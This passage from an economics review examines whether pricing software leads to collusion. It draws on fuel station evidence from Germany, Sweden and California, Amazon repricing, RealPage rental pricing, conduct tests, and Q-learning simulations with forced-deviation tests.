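If a faster response cuts the firm's profit from undercutting to 4, the threshold falls to (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3, so less patient firms can also keep prices high.

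The German stations' quick responses to price cuts fit this account. Ordinary competitors also follow a rival's cuts to some extent, but they would normally follow increases too. Adopting the software made stations quicker to follow cuts but not increases. This asymmetry is the study's best evidence of enforcement. However, the researchers had no sales data, so they could not check whether a station that cut its price lost money by doing so.

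Software can also raise prices without any punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple pricing algorithms can do so even when firms compete. Friberg illustrates one version with two firms that have no costs and face the demand

qᵢ = 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ

If the two firms choose prices simultaneously, both charge 4 and earn 32. If one firm instead has software that instantly sets its most profitable response to the other's price, the slower firm charges 4.28 because it knows that its rival will partly follow any increase. The faster firm then charges 4.07. Profits rise to 32.14 for the slower firm and 33.15 for the faster one. The effect is small here, as both prices remain well below the monopoly price of 6. This version of the model also fits the German evidence poorly. It predicts higher prices when one firm is faster than the other, but German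 margins rose only when all the stations had adopted the software.

Assad and colleagues would expect the year's delay if the programs were learning to collude, because learning programs in simulations also take a long time to settle. But managers may need a year to find settings they like, and the companies in Perth took three years to establish their routine. Only one supplier, a2i, had published much detail about its method, and it did not mention experimenting with prices, which a program would probably need to do to discover that undercutting is unprofitable. Competing stations may also have bought the same product, and Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities carry out a census of fuel-pricing software to find out.

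### Sweden, where the adoption dates were known

In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg (2025) examined petrol prices from January 2021 to August 2023, including those at a handful of stations where one chain had switched on AI pricing in 2022. The Swedish Competition Authority used a reporting law to obtain detailed data from fuel companies, and the four largest chains disclosed which pricing software they used, so Friberg did not have to guess which of them had adopted it.

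These stations began changing their prices much more often and by smaller amounts. Their margins were somewhat lower on average than those of comparable stations, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand. The adoption dates at these stations were known, so the more frequent price changes after adoption lend some support to the German method.

The lower margins in Sweden do not necessarily contradict the German result. Only one Swedish chain used AI, so its programs competed mostly with people or fixed rules, and German margins did not rise either when only some stations in a market had adopted pricing software. The Swedish data also end less than two years after the first station switched. Friberg regards the Swedish case as a pilot and warns against concluding that AI pricing is harmless. The estimate is also imprecise because only a handful of stations used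 AI, and the chain may have had particular reasons for choosing them.

The comparison stations may not have been very competitive either. Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis report that when Circle K, the price leader, changed the recommended price on its website, two other chains usually followed within an hour. Pump prices then moved toward the recommended prices. In December 2024 the authority accepted promises from all three chains to stop publishing recommended prices for private customers. If these announcements had kept prices high, the AI stations' lower margins could still have been above the competitive level.

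Software with fixed rules was much more common. Three of the four chains had used it since before the data began, so Friberg could not compare prices before and after adoption. Friberg instead compared stations that had only one competitor within ten minutes' drive. Prices were similar whether the two stations used software from the same supplier or from different ones. But stations with fixed-rule software followed price cuts faster than stations where people set the prices. The quick responses in Germany therefore do not require software that learns.

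### The California lawsuit over Kalibrate

Drivers in California have filed a proposed class action in federal court in Sacramento against BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart, Circle K, Albertsons and others over software that competing stations share (Stempel, *BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven, Walmart sued for allegedly using AI*, Reuters, June 22, 2026). The software is Kalibrate, whose supplier also had contracts with two of the German brands in Assad and colleagues' data.

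The plaintiffs allege that Kalibrate uses data from competing stations to coordinate high prices. They call it the "central nervous system" of a conspiracy, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* reports that the case concerns the owners of more than 1,700 stations and that the plaintiffs put the extra cost at 6 to 30 cents a gallon.

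The suit relies only on California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. Assembly Bill 325 added rules on shared pricing algorithms to the act, effective January 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026), the amendments also eased the requirements for a complaint, which must make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. It is uncertain how much this will help the drivers, because federal courts normally apply their own rules on what a complaint must contain.

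Stations that use Kalibrate may belong to more expensive brands or be in more expensive areas, so the alleged price difference is not yet evidence that the software raised prices. A better test would follow the German study and check whether the difference appeared only after adoption and only where all competing stations had adopted. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs could obtain the adoption dates, which the German researchers had to infer.

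Even if the plaintiffs proved their account, it would not show that pricing programs learn to collude. They allege that Kalibrate discourages stations from undercutting competitors by warning of a "downward spiral". Tacit collusion depends on firms expecting this kind of punishment, but here Kalibrate would have told its customers to expect it, so no program would have had to learn it.

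## Telling collusion from other causes in online retail and rental housing

When prices are high in a market that uses pricing software, the programs may have learned to collude, a person may have written a rule that happens to keep prices up, one firm may change prices faster than its rivals, or a single supplier may be advising all the firms. Online retail and rental housing are good places to separate these explanations because anyone can record online prices by the hour, and commercial data on apartments cover vacancies as well as rents.

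### Spotting automated sellers

No public list shows which Amazon sellers use pricing software. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) infers it from sellers' prices. Many repricing programs follow a simple rule, such as "stay 1 percent below the cheapest rival", so the seller's price should move with some other price visible on the site. The researchers compared each seller's price history with three targets: the lowest price, the second-lowest price and Amazon's own price. They used a rank correlation, which measures whether two series rise and fall together, whatever the size of the movements. They counted a seller as automated if it changed its prices often and closely followed one of the targets. This method produced the count of about 500 automated sellers mentioned earlier.

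The method only finds software that reacts to visible prices, so it could miss a program that works from its owner's sales and stock. Close tracking of a rival's prices is also weak evidence of collusion. In a well-known accident described in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, one bookseller's software set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival's software set its own at 1.270589 times the first. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book cost nearly $24 million. The prices were very high and moved together almost perfectly, but neither seller can have wanted this.

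### Retailers that update at different speeds

Brown and MacKay mainly argue in that paper that prices can rise without collusion when one firm can change its prices faster than another, as Friberg's petrol example illustrated earlier. The slow firm charges more because it expects its rival to partly match any price cut before many customers arrive. The fast firm then raises its price too but stays slightly cheaper.

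In Brown and MacKay's example, two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 1 and earn 1. If one of them can also change its price halfway through each period, the slow firm charges 1.2 and earns 1.08, while the fast firm charges 1.1 and earns 1.21. If the fast firm can respond instantly, the slow firm charges 1.5 and the fast firm 1.25. Both firms earn more when their speeds differ, so the slow firm would lose profit by matching its rival's speed, even if faster software were free.

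If the slow firm cuts its price from 1.5 to 1.3, the fast firm moves from 1.25 to 1.15 only because that is now its most profitable price. This is not a punishment, since the fast firm would charge 1.15 at that rival price whatever the slow firm had done in the past.

Such responses are harder to interpret when both firms have fast software. If each firm charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price, both end up at 1.5, which is the monopoly price in this example, and neither can gain by charging anything else. A firm that took its rival's price as fixed would instead charge 0.5 plus half of that price. It would therefore match half of a rival's price cut, while a firm using the rule that supports the monopoly price would match only a third. A test that treated closer matching of price cuts as a sign of collusion would wrongly identify the competitive pair as the colluding one.

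Brown and MacKay tested their account on hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, from April 2018 to October 2019. They do not reveal which retailer is which. Two changed prices at any hour, one in the early morning, and two just after midnight on Sundays. To check that the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones, they compared weeks in which a weekly retailer changed a product's price with weeks in which it did not. In the three days after a weekly retailer's change, the fastest retailer changed its price for the same product 13 percent more often than usual, and the second fastest 34 percent more often. The weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more than the fastest one for identical products.

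That price gap probably has a cause other than the one the theory proposes. In a 2021 draft, Brown and MacKay fitted a demand model to the five retailers and calculated that, if all of them set prices simultaneously, the most expensive would still charge 36 percent more than the fastest, because its customers are less inclined to shop around. According to the model, differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2 percent and reduced consumers' gains by 4 percent. These figures assume that the theory's mechanism is at work, and Brown and MacKay did not test it against collusion. They also had no sales data, so they estimated market shares from Google searches, and they assumed that all five retailers had the same costs.

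A fast firm can undercut its rival, but it can also make high prices the rival's most profitable choice. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) consider a firm that does this by committing its software to one pricing rule for many periods. The strategy works even if the rival cares only about current profit and so could never sustain collusion. The fast firm can earn more than it would from full collusion, and consumers can end up worse off. The rule makes undercutting unprofitable for the rival, but only the fast firm has a strategy that does this.

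### Rules that invite rivals to raise prices

Musolff (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that smaller sellers on Amazon lowered their prices by 16.93 percent when they began using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. These initial drops are not enough to show that the software benefits customers, because the companies that sell the tools also offer "resetting" rules. These rules regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to do the same, and Musolff found that competitors do follow.

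Suppose a product costs sellers $10, and one seller's software always undercuts its rival by a cent. The other seller's software also undercuts until the price reaches $12, and then jumps to $20. The first program follows it up to $19.99, and they then undercut each other back down to $12. If the price falls at a steady pace, it averages about $16. The resetting seller loses sales immediately after each jump, but in the model in Musolff's appendix, a seller that never resets against a rival that always undercuts makes no profit.

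This pattern differs from both tacit collusion and the speed mechanism. The reset gives the other seller a reason to charge more, and nobody punishes that seller for undercutting. The vendor designed the rule, so no program needs to learn anything. The pattern also means a study of adoption can give the wrong answer if it ends before enough sellers have switched to resetting.

The design of the pricing tool can affect prices even when sellers write their own rules. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. The rules then competed in pairs for 50 periods. The researchers tried adding warnings about price wars, ready-made rules and advice from a language model. Most of these variations raised prices, and prices were highest when the dashboard offered a tit-for-tat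 rule. Costs and demand were the same throughout, so the dashboard must have caused the difference, whereas the cause is much harder to establish in a real market.

Coordination also doesn't always raise prices. Sellers on Amazon bid for advertising, and if their programs learn to bid less, their costs fall and they can charge shoppers less. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found in Amazon data that the association between algorithm use and prices was less positive, or more negative, for products that were harder for shoppers to search for.

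### How a conduct test works

A conduct test compares explanations more formally. Economists first estimate demand, including how many customers a firm would lose by raising its price. They then calculate the markup, or price minus cost, that each firm would choose to maximise its own profit, and the markup it would choose to maximise the firms' joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the observed price gives two estimates of the firm's cost. The better explanation is the one whose cost estimates behave as real costs should.

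Take the demand from Friberg's petrol example, in which each firm sells 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If both charge 7, each sells 5 units. With q for a firm's sales and c for the cost of one more unit, the two explanations give

own profit: p − c = q/2 = 2.5, so c = 4.5

joint profit: p − c = q = 5, so c = 2

An investigator who knew the cost could stop here, but usually the investigator doesn't know it and has to compare markets. Suppose demand is stronger in a second market, with 15 in place of 12, and both firms charge 8.5. Joint profit maximisation again implies a cost of 2, but own-profit maximisation now implies 5.25. Competing firms would charge exactly these prices in the two markets if each extra unit cost more to supply than the last, with c = 2 + q/2. The comparison therefore doesn't establish collusion, even if there is no obvious reason for costs to be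 higher in the second market.

A third market, in which customers see the two products as closer substitutes, can settle the matter:

| A firm's sales | Joint profit, c = 2 | Own profit, c = 2 + q/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price | 7 | 7 |
| 15 − 2 × own price + rival's price | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 − 3 × own price + 2 × rival's price | 7 | 6.55 |

Competing firms have to lower their prices when their products are closer substitutes. Firms that maximise joint profit have no reason to, because a customer who moves from one to the other doesn't reduce that profit.

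The closeness of rivals can be used as an instrument here because it changes markups but should not change costs. In practice, researchers check which explanation implies costs that are less related to such instruments, after allowing for differences between products. The result is reliable only if the instrument is unrelated to costs. For example, if similar apartment buildings cluster in districts where repairs are expensive, researchers could mistake high costs for a particular kind of pricing.

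### Rents and RealPage

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) applied such a test to American apartments. Their data cover annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in 50 metropolitan areas, and include 37,216 buildings by 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used pricing software and when. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used it. Nearly all of these used either YieldStar, made by the property software company RealPage, or Lease Rent Options (LRO), which belonged to a competitor until RealPage bought it in December 2017.

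The software must have helped managers respond to changes in demand, whether or not it also helped them coordinate. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged lower rents than comparable buildings and had fewer empty apartments. Coordination alone would not lower rents in a recession. In the recovery, buildings that used the software charged more and had more empty apartments. Either faster responses to demand or coordination could explain the higher rents.

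Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at how many nearby buildings used the same software. Where more did, buildings using it charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Better responses to demand alone cannot explain this pattern, because they would make rents and occupancy rise or fall together as more buildings adopted the software. The share of neighbours using the other company's software made no clear difference.

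Landlords can have reasons other than collusion to leave apartments empty. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in work described by PYMNTS, point out that a landlord who rents an apartment today gives up the chance to rent it for more next month. Software that took this into account would raise rents and vacancies without coordination. It is less obvious why the software would raise them more in neighbourhoods where other landlords had bought the same product.

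For the conduct test, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated demand in ten cities from 2009 to 2019, using data on which households rent which kinds of apartment. A typical building that raised its rent by 1 percent would lose 3.26 percent of its tenants. If every building in the data did so, they would together lose only 1.30 percent. Landlords who maximised joint profit would therefore charge more than if they priced independently, and the difference would depend on how many close substitutes use the same software.

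Before the merger, the test favoured joint profit maximisation over own-profit maximisation among users of the same software, with a statistic of 2.93 for RealPage and 2.67 for LRO (values above 1.96 are significant). The test found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the merger, the comparison with full coordination was inconclusive, at 1.48, perhaps because RealPage kept the two systems separate.

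By these estimates, coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in affected apartments in 2019, less than 2 percent of the average asking rent in the data. With 4.2 million apartments using the software, the total is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its own monthly figure. Froeb and colleagues suggest the effect is small because when most buildings are nearly full, they cannot take in many tenants from a competitor that raises its rent, so there is less competition for coordination to remove.

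### When the demand estimate is wrong

All of these markups depend on the demand model. If economists overestimate how sensitive tenants are to rent, they will expect competing landlords to charge small markups, and ordinary rents will look collusive. Underestimating it can hide collusion, because economists will then expect large markups even from competing landlords.

Estimates for the same market can vary a lot. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) used an earlier draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, and an appendix by CEA (2024) gives that draft's estimates as 4.79 percent for a single building and 1.93 percent for all of them. For a landlord with one building, the most profitable markup as a share of rent is 1 divided by the sensitivity of demand to rent. That markup is 21 percent with the earlier estimate and 31 percent with the later one. The test still favours coordination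 with the later estimates. Calder-Wang and Kim chose to compare two explanations rather than measure the degree of coordination directly because the comparison is less affected by errors in the demand model. But if both explanations are wrong, the test can only show which one fits less badly.

CEA's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings used RealPage's algorithms, and calculated how much coordination would add to rents. It assumed that landlords face a sensitivity somewhere between the two figures above, depending on how many of them use the software. The paper is sometimes treated as further evidence against RealPage, but its calculation does not test whether landlords are coordinating.

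The software can also misestimate demand. Landlords tend to raise rents when demand is strong, so a program that naively compares rents with occupancy will underestimate how strongly tenants respond to higher rents. It would then recommend excessive rents to each landlord separately. Calder-Wang and Kim accept that their test cannot distinguish such a program from one built to maximise joint profit, or from programs that learned to coordinate.

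### One supplier or several programs

RealPage is weak evidence that independent programs will learn to collude, because a shared program can recommend high prices to competing firms from the start without learning how they react to each other. Independent programs can keep prices high only if each accounts for how the other would respond to a price cut. Clients still have to follow the shared program's advice, and managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90 percent of RealPage's recommendations. A landlord who ignored them and undercut the others might well have gained, and Calder-Wang and Kim's annual data cannot show whether anyone would have retaliated.

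According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge in the tenants' lawsuit counted the absence of an enforcement mechanism among the "imperfections" of the alleged conspiracy, along with the landlords' staggered adoption and lack of direct communication. The judge therefore applied the rule of reason, under which a court weighs the actual effects of an arrangement, rather than treating it as automatically illegal price-fixing. The Justice Department's separate case against RealPage ended in a settlement in November 2025.

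Unlike independent programs, a shared supplier can also pool its clients' data, and landlords who know more about demand may charge different rents even if each still maximises its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate this effect from collusion without knowing what information the landlords had. The method is to work out the range of costs consistent with the observed rents under any possible sharing of information. If no plausible cost falls in that range, better information cannot explain the rents, and some threat of punishment probably can. The work is preliminary.

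An authority with access to the software could test for collusion more directly by checking how the program estimates demand. RealPage has said that it uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. If the program calculates how many tenants one building would lose by raising its rent alone, it is giving each landlord competitive advice, but if it calculates how many all its clients would lose by raising rents together, it is maximising their joint profit.

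## What simulations of learning algorithms show

Economists can use simulations to check whether a detection method gives correct results, because they set the costs and demand and can look up what each program would do in any situation. For example, a program with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, so a method that finds tacit collusion between two such programs must be wrong.

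Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. Firms are unlikely to set prices with Q-learning alone, but it has few settings, and economists can interpret each one.

### How Q-learning sets a price

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning in the logit duopoly described at the start. Each program chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.428, just below the Nash price, to 1.970, just above the monopoly price. The situation, or state, is the pair of prices the two firms charged in the previous period. There are 15 × 15 = 225 states with 15 possible prices in each, so the table has 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, a) holds the program's estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges price a in state s and chooses the best prices it knows from then on.

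After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for that state. The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95.

Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the program earns 0.322, and the best value in the next state is 6.20. If α is 0.15, the new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.03. Most of the new information comes from the value of the next state. A program can therefore learn that a price cut is a bad idea even if it raises profit at first, because the cut leads to a state with low profits.

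The program also has to try prices that look worse than its current favourite. With probability ε it picks one of the 15 prices at random, and otherwise it charges the price with the highest value. This probability shrinks over time as

ε = e^(−βt)

where t is the number of periods so far. With a β of 0.000004, the program picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Eventually it is in effect a frozen policy.

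### High profits after a very long time

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β and ran 1,000 sessions for each. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 to several million periods.

The average collusion index on profits was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on α and β. It was 0.85 for the combination the researchers examined most closely, which means that each firm earned about 44 percent more than at the Nash price. The two programs charged the same constant price in only 28 percent of sessions. In about a third of sessions, prices cycled, mostly between two pairs of prices.

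An index of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the 15 prices are above the Nash price. By the demand formula, two programs that always picked at random would have an index of about 0.5. But the programs did learn to charge low prices when they had no reason to protect future profits. With a δ of 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and the gaps between the available prices could account for about 0.12 of that. Programs without memory also ended up close to the Nash price. (The index rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35, which theory does not predict and which the researchers attribute to poorer learning.)

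The patient programs also had little to gain by changing strategy. In about half the sessions, each program's strategy was the best possible response to the other's, and across all sessions the average program could have gained only 0.2 percent by switching to its best response.

Calvano and colleagues also changed the market in several ways:

| Market | Index on profits |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
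| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's cost | 0.71 |
| Two firms, demand varies at random | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

The index drops with more firms partly because the programs learn less well. A third firm increases the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, so each cell gets fewer visits if exploration declines at the same rate. When three programs explored for longer, the index rose to nearly 0.75.

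### Programs that change prices at different times

Real sellers rarely all change their prices at the same moment. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) simulated two Q-learning programs that took turns setting prices. They sold identical products, so the cheaper firm got all the customers, and each program saw only its rival's current price. When they had few prices to choose from, the programs often settled on a high price that neither could profitably abandon. With more prices available, they increasingly ended up in cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one of them jumped back to a high price, but average prices were still above the competitive level. A screen for unusually steady prices could therefore flag or miss these programs depending on how many prices they can choose from.

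Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, varied the timing itself. In their logit duopoly, each program updates its price at random moments, and whenever one updates, the other does so too with probability q. At q = 1 they always move together, and at q = 0 their timing is independent. The effect of q depended on what the programs could observe:

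- Programs that observed nothing about their rival earned high profits only when they usually moved together. At q = 0, the outcome was close to competitive.
- Programs that saw their rival's average price since their own last update also needed to move together. At q = 0, their index was barely higher than that of programs that priced at random. This is still not a competitive result, since most of the available prices were above the Nash price.
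- Programs that saw their rival's current price kept the index high even at q = 0, and they still responded to price cuts in a way that looked like punishment.

The researchers ran the programs with memory just ten times for each value of q, so the exact levels are uncertain. But the difference between seeing an average price and seeing the current one was large, so an investigator should find out which rival prices a program reads and how often. Online sellers can usually see each other's current prices, so irregular timing probably protects their customers very little.

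### High prices without any threat

Programs that cannot punish each other have still ended up with high prices in some simulations. In most proposed explanations, the programs never properly learn that undercutting would increase their profits.

The programs may charge high prices because they stop experimenting too soon. Abada and Lambin simulated competing traders in a market modelled on energy storage and attributed the high prices they found to imperfect exploration. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen. Suppose every value in the table starts at zero, and all the programs happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase. That price earns a profit, so its value rises, while the values of the untried prices stay at zero. Once exploration ends, the programs charge the high price forever. Chica and colleagues calculate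 a minimum probability for this outcome from that single sequence of choices, which proves that it is possible but not that it is common. By the same argument, programs that happen to charge the competitive price throughout exploration can get stuck there.

*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) models owners who choose how much their memoryless Q-learning programs explore. More exploration helps a program take advantage of a slower rival, so owners choose more of it than would maximise their joint profit. But whenever neither owner could gain by changing its exploration rate, both still earned more than the one-shot competitive profit. This weakens the argument that competition between owners would eliminate such high prices, although owners in this model can adjust only the exploration rate and cannot replace Q-learning with a better method.

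Another weakness of Q-learning, according to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, is that it updates only the value of the action it has just taken. A program that charges 1.80 learns nothing about what it would have earned at 1.60. In their simulations, programs that had no memory, or considered only current profit, settled on prices well above cost. Prices were much more competitive when the programs updated the values of all their prices at once, using the profit each price would have earned. But calculating those profits requires information about demand that ordinary Q-learning doesn't need.

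The programs' errors can also be correlated. Hansen, Misra and Pai studied programs that ignore their competitors and concentrate on prices that could still turn out to be the best. Klein explains that when demand is not very noisy, such programs tend to try the same prices at the same time. In the logit duopoly, cutting the price from 1.775 to 1.60 raises a firm's profit if its rival does not do the same. If both firms make the cut, each firm's profit falls from 0.322 to 0.272. A program whose cuts always coincide with its rival's will therefore estimate that cutting the price lowers its profit. Klein doubts how general this result is, because a similar effect in an earlier model disappeared after small changes to the payoffs.

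Banchio and Mantegazza found that two memoryless programs choosing between a high and a low price can alternate between them together. While both charge the high price, it earns well, and the value each program assigns to it rises. One program then tries the low price and earns more, and the other soon does the same. Both now earn little, so the value they assign to the low price falls until both return to the high price at about the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by switching a pair from simultaneous to independent updates partway through a run. After the switch, a program that returned to the high price usually faced a rival still charging the low one, and the pair ended up charging low prices most of the time.

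### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) responded to these findings in *Algorithmic collusion* by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. They call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if prices are high only because the programs miss opportunities to earn more.

To find out when each occurs, they simulated two firms that sell identical products at a unit cost of 1 to customers who will pay up to 2. They compared two ways of exploring. Some programs explored at random, as in the 2020 study. Others always charged the price with the highest estimated value but started with estimates that were far too high. Each price such a program tries earns less than estimated, so the program lowers that estimate and moves on to another price, until the estimates are realistic. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had used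 the second method.

Without memory, the programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while those with inflated starting values charged much more. When the programs could remember the previous period's prices, those that explored at random still priced competitively if they gave little weight to the future, but earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits if they gave it enough weight. The programs with inflated starting values charged high prices even when they gave the future almost no weight, so the threat of later punishment cannot explain those prices.

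Anyone who can retrain a copy of a pricing program can check whether its high prices depend on punishment by removing the copy's memory or training it to maximize only current profit. If prices stay high, they do not depend on punishment. If they fall, punishment becomes a more plausible explanation, although removing memory may also disrupt learning in other ways.

The experiment is good evidence against the claim that Q-learning charges high prices only because it learns badly, but it does not show that every high price under random exploration is genuine collusion. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analysed a version with only two prices and found that many high-price outcomes did not come from collusive equilibria. They also argue that a program without a collusive strategy can respond to a forced price cut in the same way as one that punishes the cut.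 This objection matters for the forced-deviation tests in the next section.

### Trading programs that hold back their orders

Traders can also collude by limiting how much they buy or sell. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and that every unit they buy raises the price by 1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8 and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If each buys only 3, the price rises by 6 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. But if one buys 3 and the other buys 4.5, the price rises by 7.5 and the larger buyer earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. Each trader is therefore tempted to buy more, much as a colluding seller is tempted to undercut the others.

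Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this market. Their Q-learning programs receive the asset's current value and store its value and price from the previous period. They trade alongside noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. A market maker sets the price. In a wide range of settings, the programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have in one-shot competition, but the reason depended on the market.

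When there was little random trading and the investors who ignore news were prominent, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. In the example above, a rise of 7.5 instead of 6 would show that one trader had bought too much, and the other could respond by buying more next time. If noise traders often bought a unit or two by chance, a rise of 7.5 would be much weaker evidence of this. Accordingly, the programs did not learn this strategy in noisy markets.

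The programs also traded cautiously in noisy markets, but there the cause was a bias in how they learned. Suppose, ignoring future profits for simplicity, that a program values a large order at 10 and a small one at 8, and gives its latest result a weight of 0.1. An unlucky loss of 30 on a large order lowers the value of large orders to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. The program switches to small orders and may never discover that the loss was bad luck. A lucky gain of 50 would raise the value to 14, but the program would then keep placing large orders, and their ordinary results would bring the value back down to about 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. The bias is strongest against large orders, because random price movements cause larger losses on them, and each program then benefits from the others' caution.

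Dou and colleagues count both outcomes as collusion, though they accept that the learning bias may not qualify under Calvano and colleagues' definition. Either way, the market becomes less liquid and prices reflect the asset's value less accurately. But the two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Price-trigger strategy | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
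| More weight on future profit | More collusion | Little effect |
| Fewer informed traders | More collusion | More collusion |

The extra profit also came from different sources, according to an earlier draft by Dou and colleagues. When the programs used price triggers, it came mainly from the investors who ignore news, and when the programs had the learning bias, it came mainly from noise traders. A researcher with a copy of the programs could therefore distinguish the two mechanisms by adding random orders and retraining the programs. This would be harder with market data, because random trading may increase at the same time as news, volatility or the number of traders changes.

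### From a simulation to a real market

The clearest obstacle to applying these results is how long the programs take to learn. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods on average with typical settings. A German petrol station that changed its price 20 times a day would take 116 years to reach that number. If programs at the German stations did learn to collude within about a year, they must have used a much faster method or done most of their learning before the stations switched them on. Learning time is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where millions of periods could pass in days or even hours.

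Training beforehand solves only part of the problem. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners and switched off random exploration, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because the programs had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. The index recovered almost to its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. A tenth of 850,000 periods would still take the petrol station more than eleven years.

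Better algorithms could make collusion either more or less likely. Calvano and colleagues' 2023 paper cites work by Frick in which more advanced programs learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning, but den Boer and colleagues cite a study by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated programs moved toward competitive prices. Q-learning's long learning times are also weak evidence about LLM agents, which skip this training.

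The simulated firms are also unusually alike. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* points out that they use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried performed better than Q-learning. It takes this much coordination as a sign that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. This objection is strong when firms develop their own software but weaker when they buy the same product, as many landlords did with RealPage.

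The simulations show that some programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to and without exchanging messages, and they show which features make this more likely. They cannot show how often collusion occurs in real markets, because researchers choose which algorithms and markets to simulate. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities investigating a particular case test the firms' actual programs in a close replica of the market. An authority could repeat the test with a range of plausible cost and demand estimates to see whether the result changes.

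## Testing whether a price cut is punished

To find out whether a threat is keeping two programs' prices high, a researcher can make one of them cut its price and see what the other does. This forced-deviation test uses frozen policies, so the programs cannot learn from the test itself. The researcher lets prices settle, overrides one program's price for a single round, and then lets both programs choose freely again. The cut paid if the sum, over that round and all later ones, of

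δᵗ × (cutter's profit with the cut − its profit without the cut)

is positive, where t is the number of rounds since the cut.

Tran and Yu give an example in which both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a cut of 10 percent. In the logit duopoly, this raises the cutter's profit from 0.328 to 0.367 for that round. Suppose the cutter then goes back to 1.81, and the rival responds for one round before doing the same. With a δ of 0.95, the outcome depends on how far the rival follows the cut:

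| Rival's response | Rival's next price | Response per unit of the cut | Total effect on the cutter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 1.81 | 0 | +0.039 |
| Follows as an ordinary competitor would | 1.73 | 0.43 | −0.001 |
| Matches the cut | 1.63 | 1 | −0.054 |

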